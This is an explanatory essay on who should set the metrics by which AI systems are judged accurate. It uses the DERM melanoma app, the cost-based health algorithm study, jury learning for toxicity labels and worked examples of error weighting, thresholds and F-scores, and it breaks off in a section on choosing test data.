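# Who should set the metrics by which AI systems are judged accurate

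## What an accuracy metric is and who chooses it

A performance metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs on a set of test cases into a score. When the score is meant to show how well the system gets things right, people call it a measure of accuracy and use it to compare systems, decide which one to buy, and advertise them. Different rules often rank the same systems differently, so whoever picks the rule partly decides which systems the public hears described as accurate.

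DERM, a skin-cancer app made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses a smartphone photograph of a mole and labels it as harmless or suspicious. The Associated Press story *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) repeated the company's figure for "ruling out cancer". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim to show that such a number conveys little by itself, because melanoma is rare. If 10,000 moles include 20 melanomas, a program that labels every mole "healthy" without analysing a single picture is right 9,980 times, so it scores 99.8% while finding no cancer.

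### Counting right and wrong answers

The standard tool for seeing where a system goes wrong is the confusion matrix, a table of four counts: hits (melanomas that the system flags), false negatives (melanomas that it misses), false positives (healthy moles that it flags, or false alarms) and correct rejections (healthy moles that it clears). Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give the usual formulas for three metrics built from these counts:

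- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases. This is the share of all predictions that are correct.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false positives). Of the moles that the system flags, this is the share that really are melanomas.
- Recall = hits / (hits + false negatives). Of the real melanomas, this is the share that the system flags. Medical papers call it sensitivity.

Now suppose that two invented systems, A and B, process the same 10,000 moles.

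| System | Hits | False negatives | False positives | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9,980 | 99.80% | undefined | 0% |
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9,975 | 99.85% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 19 | 1 | 400 | 9,580 | 95.99% | 4.5% | 95% |

A has the highest accuracy, followed by the program that finds nothing and then B, but B has by far the highest recall. Liu and colleagues consider it normal for metrics to produce different rankings, since each penalises errors differently.

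The choice between A and B depends on how bad each kind of error is. A sends 15 people to a dermatologist and misses ten melanomas, while B sends 419 and misses one. Anyone who prefers B is judging that a missed melanoma is many times worse than a needless appointment. The choice also depends on capacity. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), a set of theses on applied machine learning, argues that a system's overall quality doesn't matter, only its quality on the cases that somebody has the resources to act on. A clinic with 50 free appointments would care about the 50 most suspicious moles on B's list and hardly at all about the other 369.

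A and B could even be the same model. Many systems output a probability, and the people who build them set a threshold above which the system flags the mole. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but adds misses.

DERM's advertised 99.8% matches its negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled "not melanoma" that really were not melanoma. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, derives that figure from DERM's results on 33,693 skin lesions: 776 true positives, 59 false negatives, 5,973 false positives and 26,885 true negatives. Accuracy as data scientists define it, worked out from the same counts, is only 82.1%, about 15 points below the 97.5% that a program would score by clearing every lesion.

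The negative predictive value is a fairer guide here, though less impressive than it sounds. The useless program scores 97.5% on this measure too, because only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. The app reduces the share of melanomas among the cleared lesions from 2.5% to 0.2%. It raises nearly 6,000 false alarms, but these patients were already on an urgent referral, so a false alarm mostly means they still see the specialist as planned.

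### Labels, benchmarks and the people involved

To compute a metric, somebody must supply test cases and ground truth, the labels that the test treats as correct. The label for a mole may come from a biopsy or from one person's opinion. NICE, the public body that advises the NHS on new technology, assessed the app DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). It raised the concern that one study of the app used a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the ground truth for lesions without a biopsy.

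A benchmark is a shared test set with a fixed metric, which many developers run so that others can compare their systems. Following an earlier definition, *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that people take the combination to represent a task or an ability, such as reasoning. That claim goes much further than reporting a score. A system's performance objective is the full statement of what it should do well. It covers the quantity to predict, the labels, the metric, the test data and a pass mark, the score at which the system counts as good enough to use. The designer is the person or team that specifies all this. "Accuracy" can also mean, more broadly, how well a system does the task it was made for, as it does in the EU AI Act.

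A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by a system. Stakeholders can want different things from the same model. The textbook chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* describes a hypothetical company that licenses a chatbot to lawyers, who put it on their websites to attract clients. A better model answers more of the visitors' legal questions without a lawyer, which pleases the visitors but takes business from the lawyers. The visitors would be happy to judge the chatbot by the share of questions it answers correctly, while the lawyers, who pay for it, might prefer to count new clients.

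### The loss is not the metric

Developers also use a number that outsiders rarely see, called the loss. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal parameters a little at a time. Accuracy would make a poor loss because a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change any answer from wrong to right, so the score stays the same and gives the training procedure no direction. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over all cases.

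The loss that stands in for accuracy during training can rank models differently from accuracy itself. For example, two models might each classify three moles, with a threshold of one half. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all three right, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45. It gets one mole wrong, but its loss is only 0.27 because it was confident on the other two. Developers meet this problem when they choose among copies of a model saved during training. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that the copy with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the highest accuracy.

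A good score on the metric may not mean good results in use either. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, describe a "metric mismatch" that companies often run into, where a model improves on stored test data but does no better with live users. *Setting and Measuring Goals* mentions a hotel-booking service where, in many experiments, better models did not bring more bookings. So whoever chooses the metric controls what developers aim at, but may have less control over what users get.

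### Scoring free-form text

Whether a mole is a melanoma has a yes-or-no answer, but a chatbot's answer to a legal question can be right in substance and vague on an important detail. Nobody can list every acceptable wording in advance, so somebody has to grade the answer. Graders either compare two answers and pick the better one, or apply a marking scheme (a rubric) that sets out what a good answer contains.

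Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have another language model grade answers instead. They prompt it with the criteria and the answer, and it returns a verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early work in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

A model used as a judge also makes errors, which can be counted in a confusion matrix. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, compared a model judge with human raters on answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and did the reverse in only 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o scored 72.0% when graded by the humans and 62.1% when graded by the judge, on the same answers.

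Raw agreement also overstates how reliable judges are, because two graders will often agree by luck. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, defined as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than luck, and 1 means it is perfect. In *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, a model judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of the items in the marking scheme, for a kappa of 0.59.

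*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest check of this kind, with 21 model judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts had compared in pairs, the judge with the highest kappa (agreement corrected for chance) agreed with the humans 84.9% of the time, and its kappa was 0.51. Luck probably does not explain the whole drop. With two equally likely verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, and the raw figure leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, which the kappa apparently includes. For anyone choosing a judge, it is more worrying that a model can predict people's preferences well and still be bad at judging which answers are correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record whether an answer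 is objectively correct.

Problems also arise when a marking scheme doesn't cover a case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three Thai bar examiners and 26 model judges gave the same 15 essay answers. On ten of them the official scheme determined the mark, and everyone's scores were close. But the scheme did not specify how to treat a correct conclusion that omits the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. The sample is tiny, and all the contested answers concern a single exam question. Still, the study identifies a mechanism that should operate elsewhere. Evaluators usually select the judge that agrees best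 with a human panel, which filters out any judge that sides with the panel's minority. People who write the marking scheme or pick the judge are setting the metric, even if they think of their work as routine engineering.

### Who chooses now, and who should

Three organisations chose different metrics for DERM. Skin Analytics, on its page *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, sets itself recall targets agreed by a committee of dermatologists and health economists, including 95% for melanoma. NHS England wanted to discharge people with harmless lesions and save specialists' time, so its white paper put negative predictive value first and proposed a pass mark of 99%. That is close to the 98.9% that dermatologists reached in two studies where melanoma was about as rare. NICE's committee acknowledged that the app's purpose was to discharge harmless cases, but decided that recall for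 cancer was just as important.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a miss. DERM had labelled 19 of the white paper's 59 missed melanomas as another type of suspicious lesion, so a dermatologist would have reviewed them anyway. Recall for melanoma is 92.9% if those 19 count as misses, which is below the company's target, and 95.2% if they count as catches, which is just above it.

Benchmark makers usually choose the metrics for general-purpose models, and Branford and Kraft list engineers, buyers, regulators and journalists among the people who then rely on the scores. Regulators can set metrics too, though the EU AI Act leaves most of that choice to the companies that sell the systems. It matters who decides because these groups have different goals. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), model developers tend to see success as better system performance and engineers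 as meeting customers' needs, while people deciding whether to deploy a system need evidence of how it works in actual use.

Who chooses accuracy metrics is a factual question that better documentation can answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators would state who built and ran a test, whom it affects, whom they consulted, and what ethical assumptions guided their choice of metrics. Even a complete card would not settle whether the right people made that choice. That is a normative question, and neither current practice nor technical skill answers it alone.

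*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that objectives are political decisions, so data scientists should set out the options with their consequences and "the stakeholder" should choose. This division of labour is sensible enough, but there is rarely just one stakeholder. When NICE assessed DERM, the lay members of its committee were particularly concerned about missed cancers. Some healthcare professionals worried instead that the app would label low-risk lesions as high-risk and lead to more biopsies. If the only options were systems A and B, the lay members would have reason to pick B, while those professionals would have reason to pick A.

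## Deciding what counts as the right answer

The people who disagreed about DERM's errors agreed on what the app should detect, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma. Many AI systems have to find something much less definite, such as a good employee, a creditworthy borrower or a toxic comment. Somebody then has to pick a target variable, a measurable quantity that stands in for the vague idea. Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes an employer who wants to hire personable sales staff. Personability is hard to measure, so the employer may define a good employee as one with high sales. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that replaces "creditworthiness" with the probability of missing a loan payment.

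Once someone chooses sales or missed payments as the outcome to predict, the system counts as accurate if it predicts that outcome well. A high score can't show that it was the right outcome to choose.

### Defining a concept before measuring it

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems. It distinguishes a construct, which is the abstract thing to be measured, from its operationalisation, which is the procedure used to measure it. Income, for example, can operationalise socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings. The paper argues that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches like this. Developers overlook these mismatches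 when they treat the measure as if it were the construct.

A good measure should be reliable, meaning that it gives stable results as long as what it measures hasn't changed. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on one such rating and 96 the next year. His teaching is unlikely to have improved that much, so the rating probably reflected something else.

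A measure should also be valid, meaning that it captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, of which four are especially useful for judging a target variable:

- Content validity: the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Arrests are a poor measure of crime because police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other measures that people have good reason to trust.
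- Discriminant validity: the measure doesn't track things that have little to do with the concept.
- Predictive validity: the measure predicts related facts that played no part in building it.

However, measures can agree because they share a flaw. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably agree if both rely on arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these checks to language models that grade other models' answers.

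In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) turn the theory into a procedure for evaluating generative AI. Their main example is a test of how much a system's output demeans social groups.

1. The evaluators start from the background concept, which is everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. They narrow it to an explicit definition. They choose which groups to cover, list the patterns to look for (such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease) and say how the counts combine into a score.
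3. They prepare the instruments: annotators, written guidelines and a scoring procedure.
4. They apply the instruments to a sample of outputs and obtain measurements.

The evaluators then check the measurements against the definition, and the definition against the original concept. Writing the definition down separately lets people without technical training take part. Disabled people might object, for instance, that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", a gap they would have much more trouble spotting in a scoring program.

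AI researchers often don't clearly define what they are measuring. According to Wallach and colleagues, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define stereotypes only broadly. The crowdworkers who helped create the tests had to use their own judgement about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so they in effect chose part of the definition.

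Some developers reply that they already check their measures against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues answer that this tests only one narrow kind of validity, and that commonly used labels may never have been properly checked. A well-known case from American health care supports their argument.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

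Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. That is difficult to predict, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developer used future cost as a proxy for need. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

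The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers usually can't look inside a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' later health records, so they could compare the scores with both spending and illness.

The algorithm looked fair when measured against spending but not when measured against illness. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

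The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that may have reduced Black patients' care, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias, because hospitals and insurers did spend less on Black patients.

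The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is probably larger than a working system could achieve, because the simulation used illness records from the year the algorithm had to predict.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

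| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so comparing their accuracy can't show which target to use. Yet predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the bias in the original system. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

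Predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme existed partly to save money and insurers already held good data on spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a developer whose algorithm did well would have had no warning of the problem.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the rest of the model but replaced its target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

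Illness is a better target than cost, but neither directly measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Doctors can also only record conditions they have diagnosed, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are.

### How teams settle on a target

Obermeyer and colleagues could see what the developer had chosen, but not the discussions behind the choice. Passi and Barocas watched such discussions during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager hoped to improve the "quality" of these sales leads so that dealers would keep paying.

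Staff had different ideas of what made a good lead. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone that particular dealer would lend to. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so there was too little data to predict them.

The team turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The business analysts then pointed to market research suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of that cutoff, and the model did little better than chance in that range. The company eventually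 halted the project.

Passi and Barocas show that the two targets would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of an offer, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook, while shutting out everyone below it, including people some dealers would have lent to. It is not obvious which is fairer, and the team never explicitly debated the question. The choice came down to the available data, the price of more data and the needs of the business. Managers, analysts and data scientists negotiated it without the borrowers.

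This is one unsuccessful project at one company, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others there. It suggests that there may be no single person who chose the target. Each person sensibly adjusted the target to what the data allowed, and it shifted from helping dealers find customers to sorting people by credit score.

One remedy is to let more people see the consequences of a definition before a team commits to it. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive tool in which users define two versions of a good employee from real psychometric test data. The tool builds a hiring model for each definition and shows how the models differ in fairness and performance. A manager who can't read code could still object to the results.

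### Giving reasons for the choice

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) make the more demanding proposal that evaluators write an argument leading from a value to a number. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, which are specific interpretations of it. Evaluators first ask what the concept is for in the setting at hand and choose the conception that best serves that purpose. They then break the conception into measurable parts and justify the weight of each.

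The main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. If the bank follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, it should look for the error that hurts the worst-off group most. Simulations suggest that this is the false positive, which here means a loan to somebody who can't repay it. So the bank should compare false positive rates between groups. Equalising approval rates, which may sound fairer, could push members of the poorer group into loans that they default on.

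In insurance, the same concept of fairness can lead to different metrics. Health insurance often spreads costs over everyone regardless of risk, so fair premiums are equal and affordable. Car insurance usually spreads costs only among drivers with similar risks, so fair premiums can be higher for young drivers.

The second step is more convincing than the first. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the loan example, which comes from Buijsman's earlier work, relies on Rawls's influence and does not defend his theory. Someone who thinks fairness means equal access to credit could follow the same procedure and arrive at approval rates as the metric. The procedure doesn't settle which view is right, but it makes clear where the two differ. If the developer of the health algorithm had published a similar argument, a critic could have challenged the use of cost as a measure of need without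 access to any patient records.

### Whose labels become the ground truth

After choosing a target, the designer needs a label for every case. Sometimes the labels come from existing records, which can hide errors. Passi and Barocas describe systems that use arrests as a proxy for crime. If the training and test data both come from biased arrest records, a model that reproduces the bias will score well. They conclude that in this situation there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

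For other targets no record exists, so developers pay people to supply the labels. Wallach and colleagues suggest that a team labeling demeaning text might hire sociolinguists, who know how language works, or members of the groups the text demeans, who know what it is like to read it. Crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Each option could produce a different ground truth.

Annotators also disagree with one another, and developers usually keep only the majority's label. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

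Treating the majority vote as the right answer discards the minority's labels. In an invented example, five people label 100 comments. They all agree on 50 and split three to two on the rest. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100% against the majority's labels but only 80% against all 500 individual labels, and no classifier that gives one answer per comment could do better than 80%. If the same two people are in the minority on every split vote, the classifier matches their labels on half the comments and the other three people's labels on all of them.

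The drop can be large. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues introduced "disagreement deconvolution", which filters out annotators' inconsistencies and scores a classifier against the opinions that remain. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On one toxicity task, the score fell from 0.95, which made the problem look nearly solved, to 0.73 once the minority's labels counted.

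### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes letting designers choose openly whose labels a classifier should follow. Their method, jury learning, works in four steps.

1. Model each annotator. A neural network takes in a comment, the annotator's identity and self-reported characteristics such as gender, race and politics. It learns to predict how that person would rate a comment that nobody has labelled yet, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like.
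2. Choose the jury's make-up. The designer fills, say, twelve seats by characteristics, such as six women and six men. The make-up can change with the topic, so that more women judge comments about women.
3. Predict a verdict. The program randomly picks annotators who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages them.
4. Repeat. It draws 100 such juries and takes the median of their averages as the final verdict. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

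The program can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, so a user whose comment is removed could learn how much the decision depended on who was judging.

The researchers measured error as the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, had an error of 0.90 when predicting individual annotators' ratings. Adding the annotators' group characteristics reduced the error to 0.81, and then adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. So demographic categories account for less than a third of the improvement. People in the same group often disagree, and filling seats by race or gender represents opinions crudely.

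Jury learning reduced error most for the annotators for whom the ordinary classifier was least accurate. It cut error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

The researchers also tested predictions for whole panels, using 550 comments that ten people had rated. Jury learning predicted the panel's average with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Only jury learning took account of which ten people were on each panel, so the comparison favored it. The result shows that the "right" label for a comment depends considerably on whom the developers ask.

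In another study, content moderators from platforms such as Reddit and Discord designed juries for an imaginary platform. The original annotators were about 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members. Switching from the ordinary classifier to these juries changed about 14% of the decisions, mostly on comments the annotators had disagreed about. Only 16 moderators gave usable answers, so the 14% is a rough estimate.

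Jury learning makes the choice of annotators visible, but somebody still has to make it. Gordon and colleagues admit that a designer could fill a jury with racists, and they recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that others can challenge it. The jurors are also only predictions of real annotators, so they can't discuss a comment or change their minds, and the annotators themselves may never learn how the system uses their opinions. Asking a community to write its own scoring rules would give its members much more say.

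Later researchers have tested whether models of annotators preserve who agrees with whom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators, once from their real labels and once from the model's predictions. They put the results in two tables, M and M′, and calculate

difference = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

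where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0 means that the model reproduces the pattern of agreement exactly, while random labels give 0.86 to 0.93.

Zhang and colleagues compared four models (not including jury learning) on tasks such as judging whether a street looks safe. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy, 0.46 and 0.47, but their differences were 0.29 and 0.36. On whether a street looks orderly, even the best model had a difference of 0.54. Each street dataset had only ten annotators, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, a simulated jury could be roughly right about its members' individual ratings but wrong about which members would agree with each other, so designers should check for this before relying on such a jury.

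### Tasks with one right answer

A natural objection is that many tasks need none of this. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof and accepts or rejects it. It doesn't use annotators, so their backgrounds are irrelevant. Checking whether a program sorts a list correctly doesn't require annotators either.

The objection is sound for labels. No panel of mathematicians, however diverse, could improve on a proof checker's verdict about whether a proof follows from its premises. But someone still has to choose what the test should measure. Wallach and colleagues point out that tests of "mathematical reasoning" start from different ideas of it. The MATH benchmark is about problem-solving, for example, and FrontierMath is about contributions to research. Evaluators may score the final answer, the correctness of each step or the absence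 of needless steps. Two people could accept every verdict of a proof checker and still disagree about whether a correct but unreadable proof shows the ability they care about, since a proof that delights a researcher might be useless to a teacher.

Disagreement between annotators can also be random error. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring height with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus a small random error, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. Majority votes can work in the same way. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. In that case, discarding the minority's labels removes errors without excluding anyone's point of view.

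Averaging does not remove errors that tend to go in the same direction. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct this. Similarly, more votes would not help if most annotators misread the same dialect as aggressive.

Pure noise doesn't depend on who the annotator is, so knowing about the annotators can't help predict it. Information about annotators cut Gordon and colleagues' error in predicting toxicity ratings from 0.90 to 0.61, which means much of the disagreement was not noise. That alone doesn't prove that every dissenting label deserves weight, because some people simply rate more harshly than others, and prejudice can also make an annotator's labels predictable.

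It matters more whether further evidence could settle the dispute. Dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy, and whoever turns out to be wrong has no reason to want their label counted. If nobody takes a biopsy, as happened with some lesions in the DERM study that concerned NICE, the opinions of several dermatologists would usually make a better label than one dermatologist's. But no test can show whether a joke about religion is toxic. A designer who uses the majority's label for the joke is siding with the larger group of annotators, and whoever recruited the annotators decided which group was larger.

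## Choosing the measure, the test data and the pass mark

Even if everyone accepts the labels, developers must make four more choices before they can call a system accurate enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe them: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score counts as a pass. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems but gives no numbers, so it does not settle these choices. Each one depends on a view about which harms are acceptable, even though it looks technical.

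### Weighing the two kinds of error

System A misses ten melanomas and raises five false alarms, while system B misses one and raises 400. Suppose that a missed melanoma is as bad as r false alarms. Counted in false alarms, A's errors cost 10r + 5 and B's cost r + 400. B is therefore better when

r + 400 < 10r + 5, which means r > 395/9, or about 44.

Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 needless appointments should choose A, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 100 should choose B.

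Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so anyone who ranks systems by accuracy is setting r at 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat a wrongful release and a wrongful imprisonment as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers, and more than half of the papers used it. The third conference specialised in health, and researchers there preferred the area under the ROC curve.

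Balanced accuracy, a popular correction for rare diseases, is the average of the share of melanomas that a system flags and the share of healthy moles that it clears. B scores 95.5% and A only 75.0%. But the test set has 9,980 healthy moles and 20 melanomas, so missing one melanoma lowers the score as much as 499 false alarms do, which makes r 499. That number comes from how rare melanoma is in the test data, not from anyone's judgment of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. If the test set had equal numbers of melanomas and healthy moles, r would be 1.

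Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note the objection that using any such factor assumes people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some philosophers deny. A clinic that agrees with them could refuse to choose a value of r and demand a recall of 95% instead. But that demand is also a judgment about the errors, and probably a harder one to defend, because the clinic would then accept any number of false alarms to raise recall from 94% to 95% but none to raise it from 95% to 96%.

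The right value of r can also change with the setting. A false alarm does little harm if the patient is already waiting to see a specialist, as DERM's patients were. In an app for the general public, each false alarm leads to a new appointment and some worry, so r should be lower.

### From error costs to a threshold

The same reasoning shows where to set the threshold of a system that outputs probabilities. Let p be the probability that a mole is a melanoma, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the mole has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the mole is healthy. Clearing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good as clearing when

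(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is a probability of 1/(1 + r). This is 50% when r is 1, and 1/45, or about 2.2%, when r is 44. A clinic where r is 44 should therefore flag moles that are almost 98% likely to be harmless.

The rule relies on several assumptions:

- Correct decisions cost nothing. If they do have costs, c_FP has to be the extra harm of a false alarm compared with correctly clearing the mole, and c_FN the extra harm of a miss compared with a hit.
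- The costs are the same for every patient, and they add up.
- The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the moles given a probability of 10%, about 10% really are melanomas.
- Each decision is independent of the others, which isn't true of a clinic with only 50 appointments.

The assumption that all errors are equally bad is often false. Flores, Schiff and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A patient who considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms should want a threshold of 10%, while a patient who considers it as bad as 99 false alarms should want a threshold of 1%.

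### Balancing precision and recall

Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F-score. In terms of the confusion matrix it is

F = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms].

The designer chooses β. A value of 1 gives the common F1 score, and higher values put more weight on recall. Liu and colleagues recommend a β of 2, called F2, for medical tests in which a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

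| Metric | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 95.99% | A |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.09 | A |
| F2 | 0.53 | 0.19 | A |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 95.5% | B |

F2 gives recall more weight than precision, but A still scores well above B, which only overtakes it when β is above about 4.7. On a plain weighted average of precision and recall, B would score higher once recall had more than 58% of the weight. Two people who both say that recall matters more than precision could therefore end up with different systems because they used different formulas. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that changes in β have a non-linear effect, which makes it hard for an auditor to work out afterwards what priorities a designer had.

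A similar choice arises when a system sorts cases into more than two categories. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise seven types of forest cover. Its F1 score was 0.89 when every case counted equally and 0.84 when every type did, because the classifier did worse on the rare types.

Developers could instead report each metric separately, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider more transparent. Readers can then see that A has poor recall and B has poor precision. However, somebody still has to judge how much of each is enough when setting the pass marks.

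### Choosing the test data

A buyer can use a score to predict how a system will perform only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will be used on. The share of melanomas matters a great deal. It is 0.2% in the invented example, but it was about 2.5% among the referred patients in the NHS data on DERM. Suppose that A flags the same share of melanomas and wrongly flags the same share of healthy moles in both settings, and that the same is true of B.

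| | 0.2% melanomas | 2.5% melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| B's recall | 95% | 95% |
| B's precision | 4.5% | 38% |
| Value of r above which B is better than A | 44 | 3.4 |

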